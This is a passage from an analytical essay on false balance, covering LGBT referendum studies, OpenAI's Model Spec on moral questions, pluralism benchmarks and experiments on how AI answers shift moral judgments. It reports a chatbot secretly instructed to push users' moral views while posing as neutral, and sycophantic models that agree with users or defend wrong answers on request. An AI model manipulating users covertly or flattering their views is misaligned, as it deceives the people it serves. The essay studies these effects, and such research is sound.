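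*Obergefell* gives some support to critics who want newspapers to give verdicts on moral questions, since an authoritative ruling for same-sex marriage made people think that others supported it. *Lawrence* suggests that a verdict can also reduce support for a cause. In both cases the court could enforce its ruling, which a newspaper cannot do with its verdicts.

### People whose rights are on the ballot

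Referendums on same-sex marriage come closest to testing Waldron's argument about the people under discussion. But they combine several possible sources of harm: seeing the question asked at all, hearing the campaign against one's rights, and losing the vote.

In November 2012, Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington held referendums on same-sex marriage, and both sides advertised on television. Local stations broadcast across state lines, so people in parts of 12 other states saw the advertisements without having a vote. *Identifying psychological responses of stigmatized groups to referendums* (Flores, Hatzenbuehler and Gates, 2018) compared LGBT people in those areas with LGBT people elsewhere in the same states, where stations did not carry the advertisements. The data covered 939 LGBT people and about 31,000 others.

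LGBT people in areas that received 400 advertisements about same-sex marriage were 34% more likely to report stress than LGBT people who saw none. Other people were unaffected. Advertisements against same-sex marriage made LGBT people sad, and those in favor brought them enjoyment and happiness.

This design isolates the effect of the campaign well because neither group could vote in the referendums, and both lived under the same laws and could read about the referendums in the national news. Areas near a state border may still differ from the rest of the state in other ways, but such a difference would have to affect only LGBT people to explain the result.

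An advertisement in favor of same-sex marriage also reminds a gay viewer that other people are voting on whether she may marry. Since these advertisements made people happier, the reminder alone can't be what made viewers sad. But stress depended on the total number of advertisements, so hearing the matter argued repeatedly may be stressful even when some of the advertisements are supportive.

Research on Switzerland's vote on same-sex marriage also suggests that public support helps. The University of Zurich reports that the campaign had less effect on stress among LGBTIQ+ people who repeatedly came across supportive statements from the "yes" side.

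Losing a vote seems to be worse, but studies of lost votes can't separate the effect of the result from that of the campaign. In Taiwan, opponents of same-sex marriage won referendums in 2018. *Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Referendums on the Suicidal Ideation Rate* compares a survey taken 23 months before the vote with one taken a week after it. Suicidal thoughts had become more common among people who were not heterosexual but not among heterosexuals, so a general decline in mental health is an unlikely explanation. But other events during those 23 months could have affected the minority, and the researchers attribute the increase to both the result and the false rumors that opponents spread before the vote.

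The psychologist Mark Hatzenbuehler, quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly (2013), found that mood disorders rose by 37% and generalized anxiety disorder by 248% among gay, lesbian and bisexual people in US states that banned same-sex marriage. These disorders did not increase among gay, lesbian and bisexual people in states that held no debate or vote. People in the states with bans had been through a campaign, lost a vote and lived under a new ban, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

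Before *Obergefell*, LGBT adults were less happy and less satisfied with their lives than other adults. The Williams Institute's *Emotional well-being of LGBT people improved after marriage equality ruling* reports that these gaps disappeared immediately after the decision. A ruling against same-sex marriage would also have settled the question, so settling it does not by itself explain the improvement.

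None of these studies compares people who faced a vote on their rights without a hostile campaign to people who faced no vote. So while they establish fairly well that hostile advertising does harm, they don't establish that merely asking the question does. A sober two-sided article is closer to merely asking, because it presents the case against the group once, alongside the case for it, and does not decide anyone's rights.

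People also learn from a referendum how many of their neighbors voted against them. Supporters of same-sex marriage won all four American votes in 2012, but gay residents of those states still learned that nearly half the voters had taken the other side. A black applicant who reads that "people disagree" about hiring by race gets no such figure. If she guesses that the split is nearly as even, she will expect far more hostility from employers than she has reason to.

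## What AI systems are told to do with moral questions, and what they do

A company that makes an AI assistant has to decide in advance which moral questions deserve two sides, whereas an editor can decide case by case. Users may ask the assistant about anything, and nobody at the company reads the answers first. Some companies publish their decisions. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a long set of rules with sample questions and answers.

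### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version gives different instructions for different moral questions.

- Asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally describe relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
- Asked about violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide or slavery, it should clearly say that they are wrong.
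- Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality." OpenAI's example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

When a question has several sides, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each significant view and divide its attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support."

OpenAI concedes that the assistant may stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong, but says an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it." This assumes that a neutral answer doesn't shape people. The experiments on balanced news coverage give some reason to doubt that, at least when it comes to how much agreement people think there is. But a verdict would influence users too, so OpenAI can't avoid the problem by having the assistant give more verdicts.

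The rule is a default that users and developers can change. For example, if a user asks for a one-sided essay, OpenAI wants the assistant to write it. OpenAI's sample argument that Stalin was a good leader begins with the fact that his regime caused the deaths of millions. That opening works much like a weight-of-evidence statement, even though the user asked for only one side.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* announced additional principles for users under 18. In March 2026, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* called the Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. OpenAI's models don't always follow it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that they followed an earlier version much better than the company's best system had the previous May, but still had "significant room for growth."

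### Racial hiring, affirmative action and the cases between

Under the rule, the answer to the hiring question is most likely a plain "no." International treaties treat racial discrimination as a violation of human rights, and it is hard to name a valid opposing view. But OpenAI's two examples of violations, genocide and slavery, are so extreme that they are little help in deciding which milder cases count.

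The rule is less clear if the user asks whether the law should let an employer hire by race. Some libertarians condemn the practice but think it should be legal. OpenAI's examples don't separate the moral question from the legal one. In them, the assistant takes a position on "Should slavery be legal?" but not on "Should euthanasia be legal?", though both ask about the law. An assistant could follow the rule by condemning racial hiring and then presenting two sides on whether to ban it, or by treating both the moral and the legal question as settled.

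OpenAI has its models treat affirmative action as an open question. It gives two acceptable replies to a user who asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action. In one, the assistant says that it has no opinion and offers to present several. In the other, it calls the topic complex and gives each side a sentence, including the critics' view that affirmative action is "a form of discrimination." The question would also count as open under most standards for identifying false balance.

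The rule gives little guidance on questions that fall between these two cases. Suppose a user asks whether a religious school may refuse to hire a teacher because he is gay. Someone who sees the refusal as a violation of a fundamental right will expect a verdict, while someone who sees a conflict between equality and religious freedom will expect to hear both sides. Dividing attention by acceptance and evidence doesn't help much, because a view can be widely accepted but poorly supported. OpenAI also doesn't say whose acceptance counts. Where most people think homosexuality is wrong, an assistant that went by local opinion would give most of its answer to the school's case.

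Even when the right proportions are clear, giving a view less space does not show how widely it is accepted. A reader who sees one sentence for the owner's argument and five against it has to guess what the imbalance means. In the German experiments with a televised vaccine debate, outnumbering the denier five to one made no reliable difference to viewers' attitudes. The weighted answer avoids the guesswork by stating that few people defend racial exclusion.

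OpenAI restricts what its assistant does more than what it says. When the assistant helps someone make a decision, it may not favor people based on protected traits unless the law or the context requires it, and users can't override this rule. An employer therefore shouldn't be able to get ChatGPT to rank white applicants first. But the same employer can tell it to argue for one side of a moral question instead of staying neutral, which is its default, as long as the argument stays within OpenAI's limits on hateful and extremist content.

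### Overton pluralism

Some researchers think an assistant should present a broader range of views than two sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, calls a model *Overton-pluralistic* if it gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it or if a large part of the population would agree with it.

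That "or" joins two standards that Michael Hand keeps separate. The first half resembles his epistemic criterion, and the second is close to the behavioral criterion, which he rejects. Requiring agreement from a large part of the population excludes views held by very few people, but not widely held moral objections to homosexuality, which Hand considers indefensible. A model could therefore be fully Overton-pluralistic and still do what Hand calls "tantamount to deception."

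Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give two measures for testing whether a model meets the aim. *Coverage* is the share of the views people support that the model names. *Validity* is the share of the views the model names that people support. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set that the model names, then:

Coverage = (number of views in both H and M) / (number of views in H)

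Validity = (number of views in both H and M) / (number of views in M)

A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, including some that nobody holds. Validity penalizes it for that.

The scores depend heavily on which views go into H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers ask 100 people whether an employer may take race into account, and get four answers:

- 55 people say never.
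- 38 say only to help groups that discrimination has held back.
- 5 say that it is wrong but that the law should allow it.
- 2 say that an employer may do so for any reason, including to exclude a race.

Model A names the first, second and fourth views. Model B names only the first and second.

| | H contains every view that anyone holds | H contains views held by at least 10 people |
|---|---|---|
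| Model A, coverage | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Model A, validity | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Model B, coverage | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Model B, validity | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

Model A includes the case for excluding a race, so it does better if every view counts and worse if a view needs ten supporters. A panel of ethicists might choose a third set of views, keeping the libertarian one that only five people hold and dropping the exclusionist one. Wu and Bodhwani therefore warn that it matters who proposes the views and who judges them defensible.

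Neither measure records how a model presents the views it names. An answer that presents the hiring question as two-sided would get the same scores as one that mentions the same views but gives one more weight, even though this difference is what critics of false balance care about.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to train models to name more views. On one test of coverage, a small model trained this way averaged 41.3, compared with 23.2 for the same model when it was only prompted to give several views. If companies adopt such training, the people who choose the set of views will decide which moral positions millions of users hear about.

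### Asking people whether an answer represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of Overton pluralism, collected views from 1,208 ordinary Americans and tested eight models on 60 questions. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three questions and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it. Participants also voted on one another's opinions, and an algorithm used the votes to group people with similar views. A model counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4.

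On average, the models covered 35% to 41% of the views. Even combining the most representative answers from all eight would have covered only 69%. The models did better when Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave larger groups more weight, which suggests that the models tend to miss less common opinions. On gun control, for instance, participants fell into six groups. Seven models represented none of these groups, and OpenAI's o4-mini represented two, which together included about two thirds of the participants.

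On trans rights, two models with the same plain score represented very different shares of participants. Participants fell into three groups, and Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 each represented one, so both scored 33%. But the group Llama 3.3 represented contained 81% of participants, while GPT-4.1's contained 17%.

This benchmark tests for the opposite of false balance, since a model loses points for leaving out a view but not for giving one too much standing. It also can't show how models handle questions like racial hiring, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues wanted to study real disagreement. They took their political questions from an existing set of 30 and dropped those on which nearly everyone agreed.

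The ratings may even be lower for an answer that says how much support each view has. Someone who thinks that owners may hire as they please might feel fairly represented by "Others hold that a business belongs to its owner," but would probably give a lower rating to an answer that added that few people agree. A developer who trained a model to raise such ratings could end up teaching it to leave that information out.

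An answer can also cover many views and still seem to favor one. In an earlier study, people compared models' answers for political slant. Among the seven models that appear in both studies, those rated more slanted tended to cover more views (the correlation between coverage and slant score was −0.41, with negative scores meaning a lean toward Democrats). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but o4-mini, which covered the most views on political questions, was also rated among the most slanted.

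### Llama 4 and conversion therapy

In 2025, GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, complained that Meta's Llama 4 treated conversion therapy as one side of a debate. Conversion therapy is the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The main American medical and psychological associations reject it as ineffective and harmful.

Meta announced that it wanted Llama to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not favor some views over others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that the company gave the left-leaning bias of language models as its reason. The policy covers contentious issues in general, so its effect depends on which issues Meta considers contentious. Conversion therapy is contentious in the sense that people argue about it and lawmakers disagree over banning it.

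The complaint is strongest on the factual question of whether conversion therapy works. An answer that gives doctors and the therapy's supporters equal standing on that question is false balance, like an article that pairs a climate scientist with a doubter. Whether the law should stop an adult from seeking the therapy is a different question, and someone might oppose a ban and still think the therapy useless. An assistant that treats the two as one question can make a discredited treatment look respectable, because the arguments for personal freedom are better than the arguments that the treatment works.

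The benchmark included conversion therapy, which allows a rough comparison. Llama 4 covered 4 of 13 views on it, the same number as its predecessor, Llama 3.3, and one fewer than o4-mini. So Llama 4 did not stand out for representing unusual opinions on the subject. This doesn't refute GLAAD, because the benchmark did not measure how much legitimacy the answers gave each view. A person can feel represented by an answer that also tells him the evidence is against him.

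The percentages that Poole-Dayan and colleagues report fit a total of 61 people in 13 groups. Two of the groups contained 50 of those people, so the other 11 must have contained one person each. To get a perfect score, a model would have to satisfy every one of those 11 people. If one of them believed in conversion therapy, the model would lose points for leaving that person unsatisfied. The version of the score that weights groups by size mostly avoids this problem, and all eight models scored between 82% and 87% on it.

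### How often models give both sides

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested leading chatbots on political questions designed by researchers and classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. The Post reported, in an article reprinted by Jewish World Review, that President Trump had accused chatbots of bias against conservatives and signed an order calling for "neutral, nonpartisan tools."

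Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. At most about a fifth of GPT-5.5's answers can have included both sides, although OpenAI instructs the assistant to describe every significant view on such questions.

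The Post limited answers to 30 words, which may explain part of that gap, since a model with so little room may simply answer the question. The limit also makes weighted answers nearly impossible. Saying that people disagree and giving each side of the hiring question a sentence takes 27 words, while describing the owner's view and then saying how few people, laws and philosophers support it takes about 45. Users who set no limit get much longer answers, and the proportions could differ.

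The Post's categories also don't distinguish a two-sided presentation from a weighted answer, since both contain arguments from each side. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), by Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett, has the same limitation. It sorts answers to yes-or-no questions into "yes," "no," "both" and "other," and an answer that mentions a view only to say that hardly anyone holds it could count as "both."

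A balanced answer from Gemini is only weak evidence that a question is open, because Gemini gives both sides so often. The Decoder reports that Gemini was the outlier even on whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. GPT-5.5 rarely gives both sides, so a user has more reason to take notice when it does. But most users don't know how often either model gives both sides, and someone who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini could easily conclude that many questions are more open than she had thought.

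Other researchers complain that models leave too much out. *POW* (2025), short for "Political Overton Windows," gave models writing tasks designed to draw out political positions indirectly. Most models rarely took up positions that were strongly authoritarian or that combined free markets with personal liberty. The libertarian defense of an owner's right to hire as he likes is in the second group, so some models may be less likely to state it than a newspaper reporter. *POW* suggests that the companies may consider such positions too radical, but the models' training data could produce the same pattern without anyone at the companies choosing it.

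### When the user's opinion comes first

Unlike a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer can change with what the user has just said. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub et al., 2026) tested this on six models with ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt stated the user's belief and then asked a question to be answered "Yes or No," with a brief explanation. Some prompts also told the model to look for reasons that supported or challenged that belief. The researchers submitted every prompt ten times.

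The models nearly always answered yes or no, as the prompt required. The share of other replies, which included refusals, hedging and balanced discussion, ranged from 0% to 11% and was usually zero. The exceptions were mostly on LGBT rights and abortion. All of these replies came from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none from the three models with freely available weights. Adas and colleagues suggest that companies can "hard-code" models to avoid answering directly on such topics, but ordinary training could also have this effect.

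On LGBT rights, the replies avoided a yes or no only when the user had said that LGBT people should not have equal rights. They did so in 50 of the 480 replies to those users, or about 10%, and in none of the 445 replies to users who said LGBT people should have equal rights.

Some replies went beyond hedging and agreed with users who opposed equal rights. Without any instruction to support or challenge the user, 17% of replies to these users agreed with them and 73% contradicted them. When the user favored equal rights, about 1% of replies opposed equal rights. The questions were the same, so the difference seems to come from the user's stated belief. Averaged over all topics and models, a stated belief had only a modest influence.

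Direct instructions had much more effect. Half of the instructions asked for the correct answer, so a model that ignored them and always answered a factual question correctly would appear to obey half the time. On whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the models obeyed 75% of the time. If they were always right when told to give the correct answer, they must have given the wrong answer about half the time when told to give the wrong one. Some defended the wrong answer by saying that the angles add up to something else on curved surfaces. Moral questions offer even more material for such defenses, since there is nearly always some argument for the other side.

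A user's stated opinion also affects the answers models give in freer conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written comments into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Models included a narrower range of views once the user had revealed a belief. Adas and colleagues found that models were more likely to give a noncommittal reply on LGBT rights when the user opposed equal rights. In both cases the answer may have moved toward the user's view, although the effects may look opposite. A model can do this by hedging when it would otherwise contradict the user, or by leaving out the other side when it would otherwise give both.

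Users can also build a belief into a question without stating it, as in "When may an employer turn someone away because of their race?" On a panel, anyone could challenge that premise, but in a private chat only the assistant can. If it replies with a list of circumstances, it has accepted the premise before presenting any sides. In the prompts that Adas and colleagues wrote, the user states the belief openly, which gives a model a clearer chance to disagree than a loaded question does.

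The employer who prefers white applicants is more likely than most people to phrase his question in one of these ways. The results on LGBT rights suggest that testing a model with neutrally worded questions could miss the answers that people like him receive, though they don't show how a model would answer him about race, where the norm against discrimination is stronger.

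## Experiments with people who get AI answers on moral questions

Several groups of researchers have measured how AI answers to moral questions affect the people who read them, an effect that audits of AI models don't measure. Nearly all of these groups tested persuasion, using an AI that either tells people what is right or argues against what they think.

### Verdicts and counterarguments

In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave people advice before asking for their judgment. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a human "moral advisor." The advice was for or against pushing, with or without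 reasons. The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants then said that pushing the stranger was right.

| Supposed source and type of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The verdict made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, but neither the reasons nor the supposed source made a significant difference. Krügel and colleagues counted only people who could say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was, so the effect may be smaller among inattentive readers. Nobody read a two-sided answer, so the experiment can't show how one would compare.

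Krügel and colleagues suspect that people took ChatGPT's advice because it offered a way out of a painful choice. If so, a verdict should influence people less on race-based hiring, where few feel torn. A two-sided answer to the footbridge dilemma would offer no way out. ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on that dilemma by the time they published.

Reasons did matter in a Russian experiment with 165 people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave participants 18 dilemmas similar to the footbridge one. On 12 of these, three groups first heard answers chosen to contradict what most participants would say. One group heard them from six actors on a video call, who all agreed. The other two heard them from a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, but that was really a set of recordings played by a researcher. In one of these two groups, the voice also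 gave a sentence or two of moral reasoning with each answer. A fourth group, the control, heard no answers.

Participants conformed more to the AI that gave reasons than to the one that didn't (*d* = 0.80). They conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to the six people, but with about 40 participants in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The conformity score is also puzzling, because Venerina and colleagues say they took their reference answers from the control group, which had heard no opinions, yet they count closeness to those answers as conformity. This study, too, tested the effect of verdicts, since the supposed AI never presented two sides.

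*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Japan on what happens when an AI disputes a person's answer. The researchers asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about the footbridge dilemma and a milder version, in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley toward one person. Each participant then read aloud a counterargument from ChatGPT and answered again.

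About 32% reversed their judgment on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. Older people reversed more often than younger people (39% to 23% on the switch and 41% to 32% on the footbridge), but the overall age difference was just short of statistical significance. On the footbridge, older people who reversed also scored lower on most tests of cognitive ability. Age may not be the cause, because 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older group.

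The scale had six points and no midpoint, so a shift as small as "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a "reversal." An experimenter reminded all participants of their first answer before they read a counterargument. No group simply answered twice, so we can't tell how many people would have switched anyway.

Most people have never had to decide dilemmas like these. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* suggests that people with firm views respond differently. In this 2025 experiment, chatbots tried to persuade 336 people by appealing to political values. Moderate people seemed easier to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed.

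### Persuasion in a neutral voice

An AI can also push people in one direction while sounding neutral. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position," but also told it which way to move each person's judgment and not to reveal this.

Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act itself. If the participant had rated it above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating points, such as pressure on the person who did it. If the rating was below 5, it raised points such as foreseeable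 harm. For the other four acts, a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
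| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate changes are more certain than the lasting ones. As with the students who opposed torture, people who give extreme ratings may later give milder ones even if nobody persuades them. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts that the chatbot had not discussed. When people had initially rated these acts above 5, their ratings stayed the same over the five minutes but fell over the following two weeks. Some of the more lenient ratings at the end might therefore have appeared without any persuasion.

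Participants also rated how much punishment the person in each story deserved, which is a closer measure of how acceptable they found the act. The chatbot had a small effect on these ratings right after the conversation, but two weeks later they did not reliably differ overall from the ratings for the comparison acts. People can apparently come to see an act as less wrong and still want the same punishment for it, at least when the chatbot has argued only about how wrong the act is.

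The experiment tested persuasion, because the chatbot selected points that favored one direction. It shows that an AI can change people's moral judgments while sounding neutral, but it doesn't show that a balanced discussion changes them. To test that, Teng and colleagues would have needed another chatbot that discussed the same acts and gave equal attention to both sides.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people didn't notice the influence. This evidence is indirect, because being convincing about cats is different from being convincing about nepotism. But if people didn't notice, users couldn't rely on an assistant's even tone to judge whether it had chosen its arguments evenly.

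### Where balance was one of the conditions

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants each prepared for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or presented both sides. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot were more likely to change their opinion than those in the other two groups, though they trusted their chatbot less.

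Song and colleagues used the balanced chatbot as the baseline, expecting it to change opinions little or not at all. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether balance had an effect. Participants also discussed the issue with another person afterward, so the changes in opinion may partly reflect that conversation.

Arguing with an AI can also improve people's opinion of those who disagree with them. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people defended their own political position against an AI. Compared with writing an essay without an AI, this reduced polarization in their opinions (*d* = 0.43) and in their feelings toward opponents (*d* = 0.33). This was also persuasion, because the AI argued only for the other side. But the experiment measured how people judge those who hold a view, which most of these experiments did not.

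No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of a verdict, a two-sided presentation and a weighted answer from an AI on the same moral question, by measuring how open people think the question is or how acceptable they think it is to voice either view. To run one, researchers would only need to assign people at random to one of the three answers and question them afterward.

### Answers that both sides approve of

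The largest study of balanced AI answers measured whether readers approve of them, not whether the answers legitimize a position. It tested a standard that Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls *maximum equal approval*. Under this standard, when an AI is asked a controversial question, it should consider the answers that people on each side approve of equally and give the one with the highest approval. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, modeled this on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes so that the participants agree that the text presents their views fairly.

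To apply the standard to a set of possible answers, researchers follow three steps.

1. Ask people on each side how much they approve of each answer.
2. Discard any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answers that remain form the *Pareto frontier*.
3. From those, pick the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

The third step picks the answer on the frontier for which the two sides' levels of approval differ least.

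Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues that divide the public, including abortion, the death penalty and affirmative action. They used 200 questions, nearly all from Reddit posts. Some were neutral and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Each question got eight answers. Five AI models each gave their usual answer, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one with equally long paragraphs for both sides and a closing line on the trade-offs.

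Each participant gave their position on four of the issues and read one answer on each. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response." The table shows average agreement with that statement for some of the answers, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), with 0.5 as neutral.

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
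|---|---|---|
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's usual answer shows why equal approval isn't enough. The two sides rated it almost the same, but both preferred the balanced answer, so the second step would discard the usual one. Stray and colleagues applied the standard to each issue separately, and the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20.

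On every issue, at least one type of answer averaged above 0.60 with both sides. A score of 0.60 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so it indicates mild approval, not that 60% of people approved.

People approved only slightly less of a balanced answer than of one that took their own side. Approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals, and ratings of whether the answer was fair barely changed. But approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

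Few readers complained of false balance. Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low, and a model that sorted the comments accompanying those ratings found this complaint in about a tenth of them. That is roughly one rating in 250, although nobody sorted the comments that came with middling ratings. Americans disagree on the issues tested, so the complaint would probably be much more common for a question such as whether an employer may refuse to hire black applicants.

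### Approval and standing

Approval from both sides can't show whether a position gained legitimacy. Stray and colleagues asked people for their own position before they read the answer but not after. The researchers also didn't ask them how many others held each view, whether the question was open, or whether anyone deserved criticism for taking the other side.

High approval from both sides doesn't show whether a two-sided answer has the effect critics fear or no effect at all. Suppose a reader who opposes racial hiring approves of such an answer because it states her reasons well. The answer might also raise her estimate of how much of the public disagrees with her from 3% to 20%, but her approval would be the same if it hadn't. The few people who favor racial hiring might approve because the answer makes their view look respectable.

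The standard is harder to defend when one side is small, because it ignores how many people are on each side. In a hypothetical group where 95 people think racial hiring is wrong and 5 think it is permissible, the standard would give both views the same weight.

| Answer | Approval among the 95 | Approval among the 5 | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict that it is wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
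| Weighted answer | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Two-sided presentation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

None of the three answers does better with one side without doing worse with the other, so all three are on the frontier. Under maximum equal approval, the two-sided presentation is the best answer, although it has the lowest average. Stray and colleagues count the extra weight for small groups as an advantage because minorities often have less power, but here the minority is people who would exclude others because of their race.

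The standard would probably never get that far on racial hiring, because a position counts as a side only if many people hold it or it matters to many people. Stray and colleagues suggest a method of choosing sides that guarantees a place to any like-minded group of at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of sides. A group of 5% would be guaranteed a place only if there were at least 20 sides. Stray thinks three to five may be the practical limit, so a group would need between a fifth and a third of the population to be guaranteed a place. Opponents of affirmative action would easily qualify. Choosing the sides therefore settles most of the argument about false balance before anyone's approval is considered.

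Stray writes that an AI needn't normally argue that the earth is flat, but should include the best arguments for this if the user is a flat-earther, because leaving out the user's perspective would be disrespectful. Applied to hiring, this exception would give the employer who privately prefers white applicants the best case for his view, although he is the person critics would least like to encourage. But Stray also accepts that developers should build some moral commitments into their systems, such as preventing racist answers, so he might not extend the exception that far.

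Stray and colleagues consider the objection that repeating terrible ideas will spread them. They reply that an idea with enough supporters to cause a recognizable controversy is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic politics may turn against democracy. These are reasons to mention such an idea, but not to give it half the answer. A weighted answer could include it without suggesting that the public is evenly split, but Stray and colleagues didn't test one.

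### How an AI answer differs from a news story

When a newspaper runs an article on whether employers may hire by race, an editor has decided the question is worth raising. An AI assistant discusses it because the user asked, so the topic alone gives the user no evidence that anyone else considers the question open. Levy's argument that people vouch for a speaker by inviting them therefore applies less fully to an AI answer. But the assistant still chooses which views to include, and the user may draw conclusions from that choice.

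In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their own lives with an AI that always treated their behavior as justified. Some saw a label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made the AI seem slightly less objective to them (*d* = −0.11), but it did not reliably change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

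This experiment tested labels on one-sided answers that agreed with the user, not on balanced answers. But its results are less encouraging for disclaimers than those of the German vaccine experiments, in which warning people about false balance reduced some of its effects. People may find it easier to discount a stranger's argument on television than an answer that takes their side in a quarrel.

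An AI's answer is also private. When Venerina and colleagues' participants heard six other people's opinions, 56% of what they said aloud differed from what they wrote on their own forms. The figure was 2.6% among those who heard the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% among those who heard the one that didn't. People seem to have gone along with the group in public while keeping their own opinions, and they had less reason to do that with a machine. A change of mind after a private AI answer may therefore be more sincere than one made in front of others. But the employer learns nothing about his colleagues from an AI's answer, as he would from an election result.

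Users may see an AI as more impartial than a person. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study in which 302 people considered an AI that either enforced moral rules or made moral decisions. Those who considered the enforcer were more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives, while those who considered the decision-maker thought more about the need for a human touch. In Venerina and colleagues' study, one participant who heard only the AI's answers called it "a soulless machine," while some participants saw the AI that gave reasons as well informed about ethics.

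There is less evidence that this impression makes people follow an AI. Among participants who took the footbridge advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated advice with reasons as more plausible than did those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79, on a scale from 0 to 6), but they rated its source lower on moral authority (2.79 against 3.19). The supposed source made no significant difference to the participants' judgments. Trust in AI didn't predict who changed their mind in the Japanese experiment either.

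Whether people see an AI assistant as impartial might matter more when it gives a two-sided answer, though nobody has tested this. Readers can discount an article's balance if an editor seems to have added it to avoid complaints, but users may take an assistant's balance at face value if they think it has no such motive.

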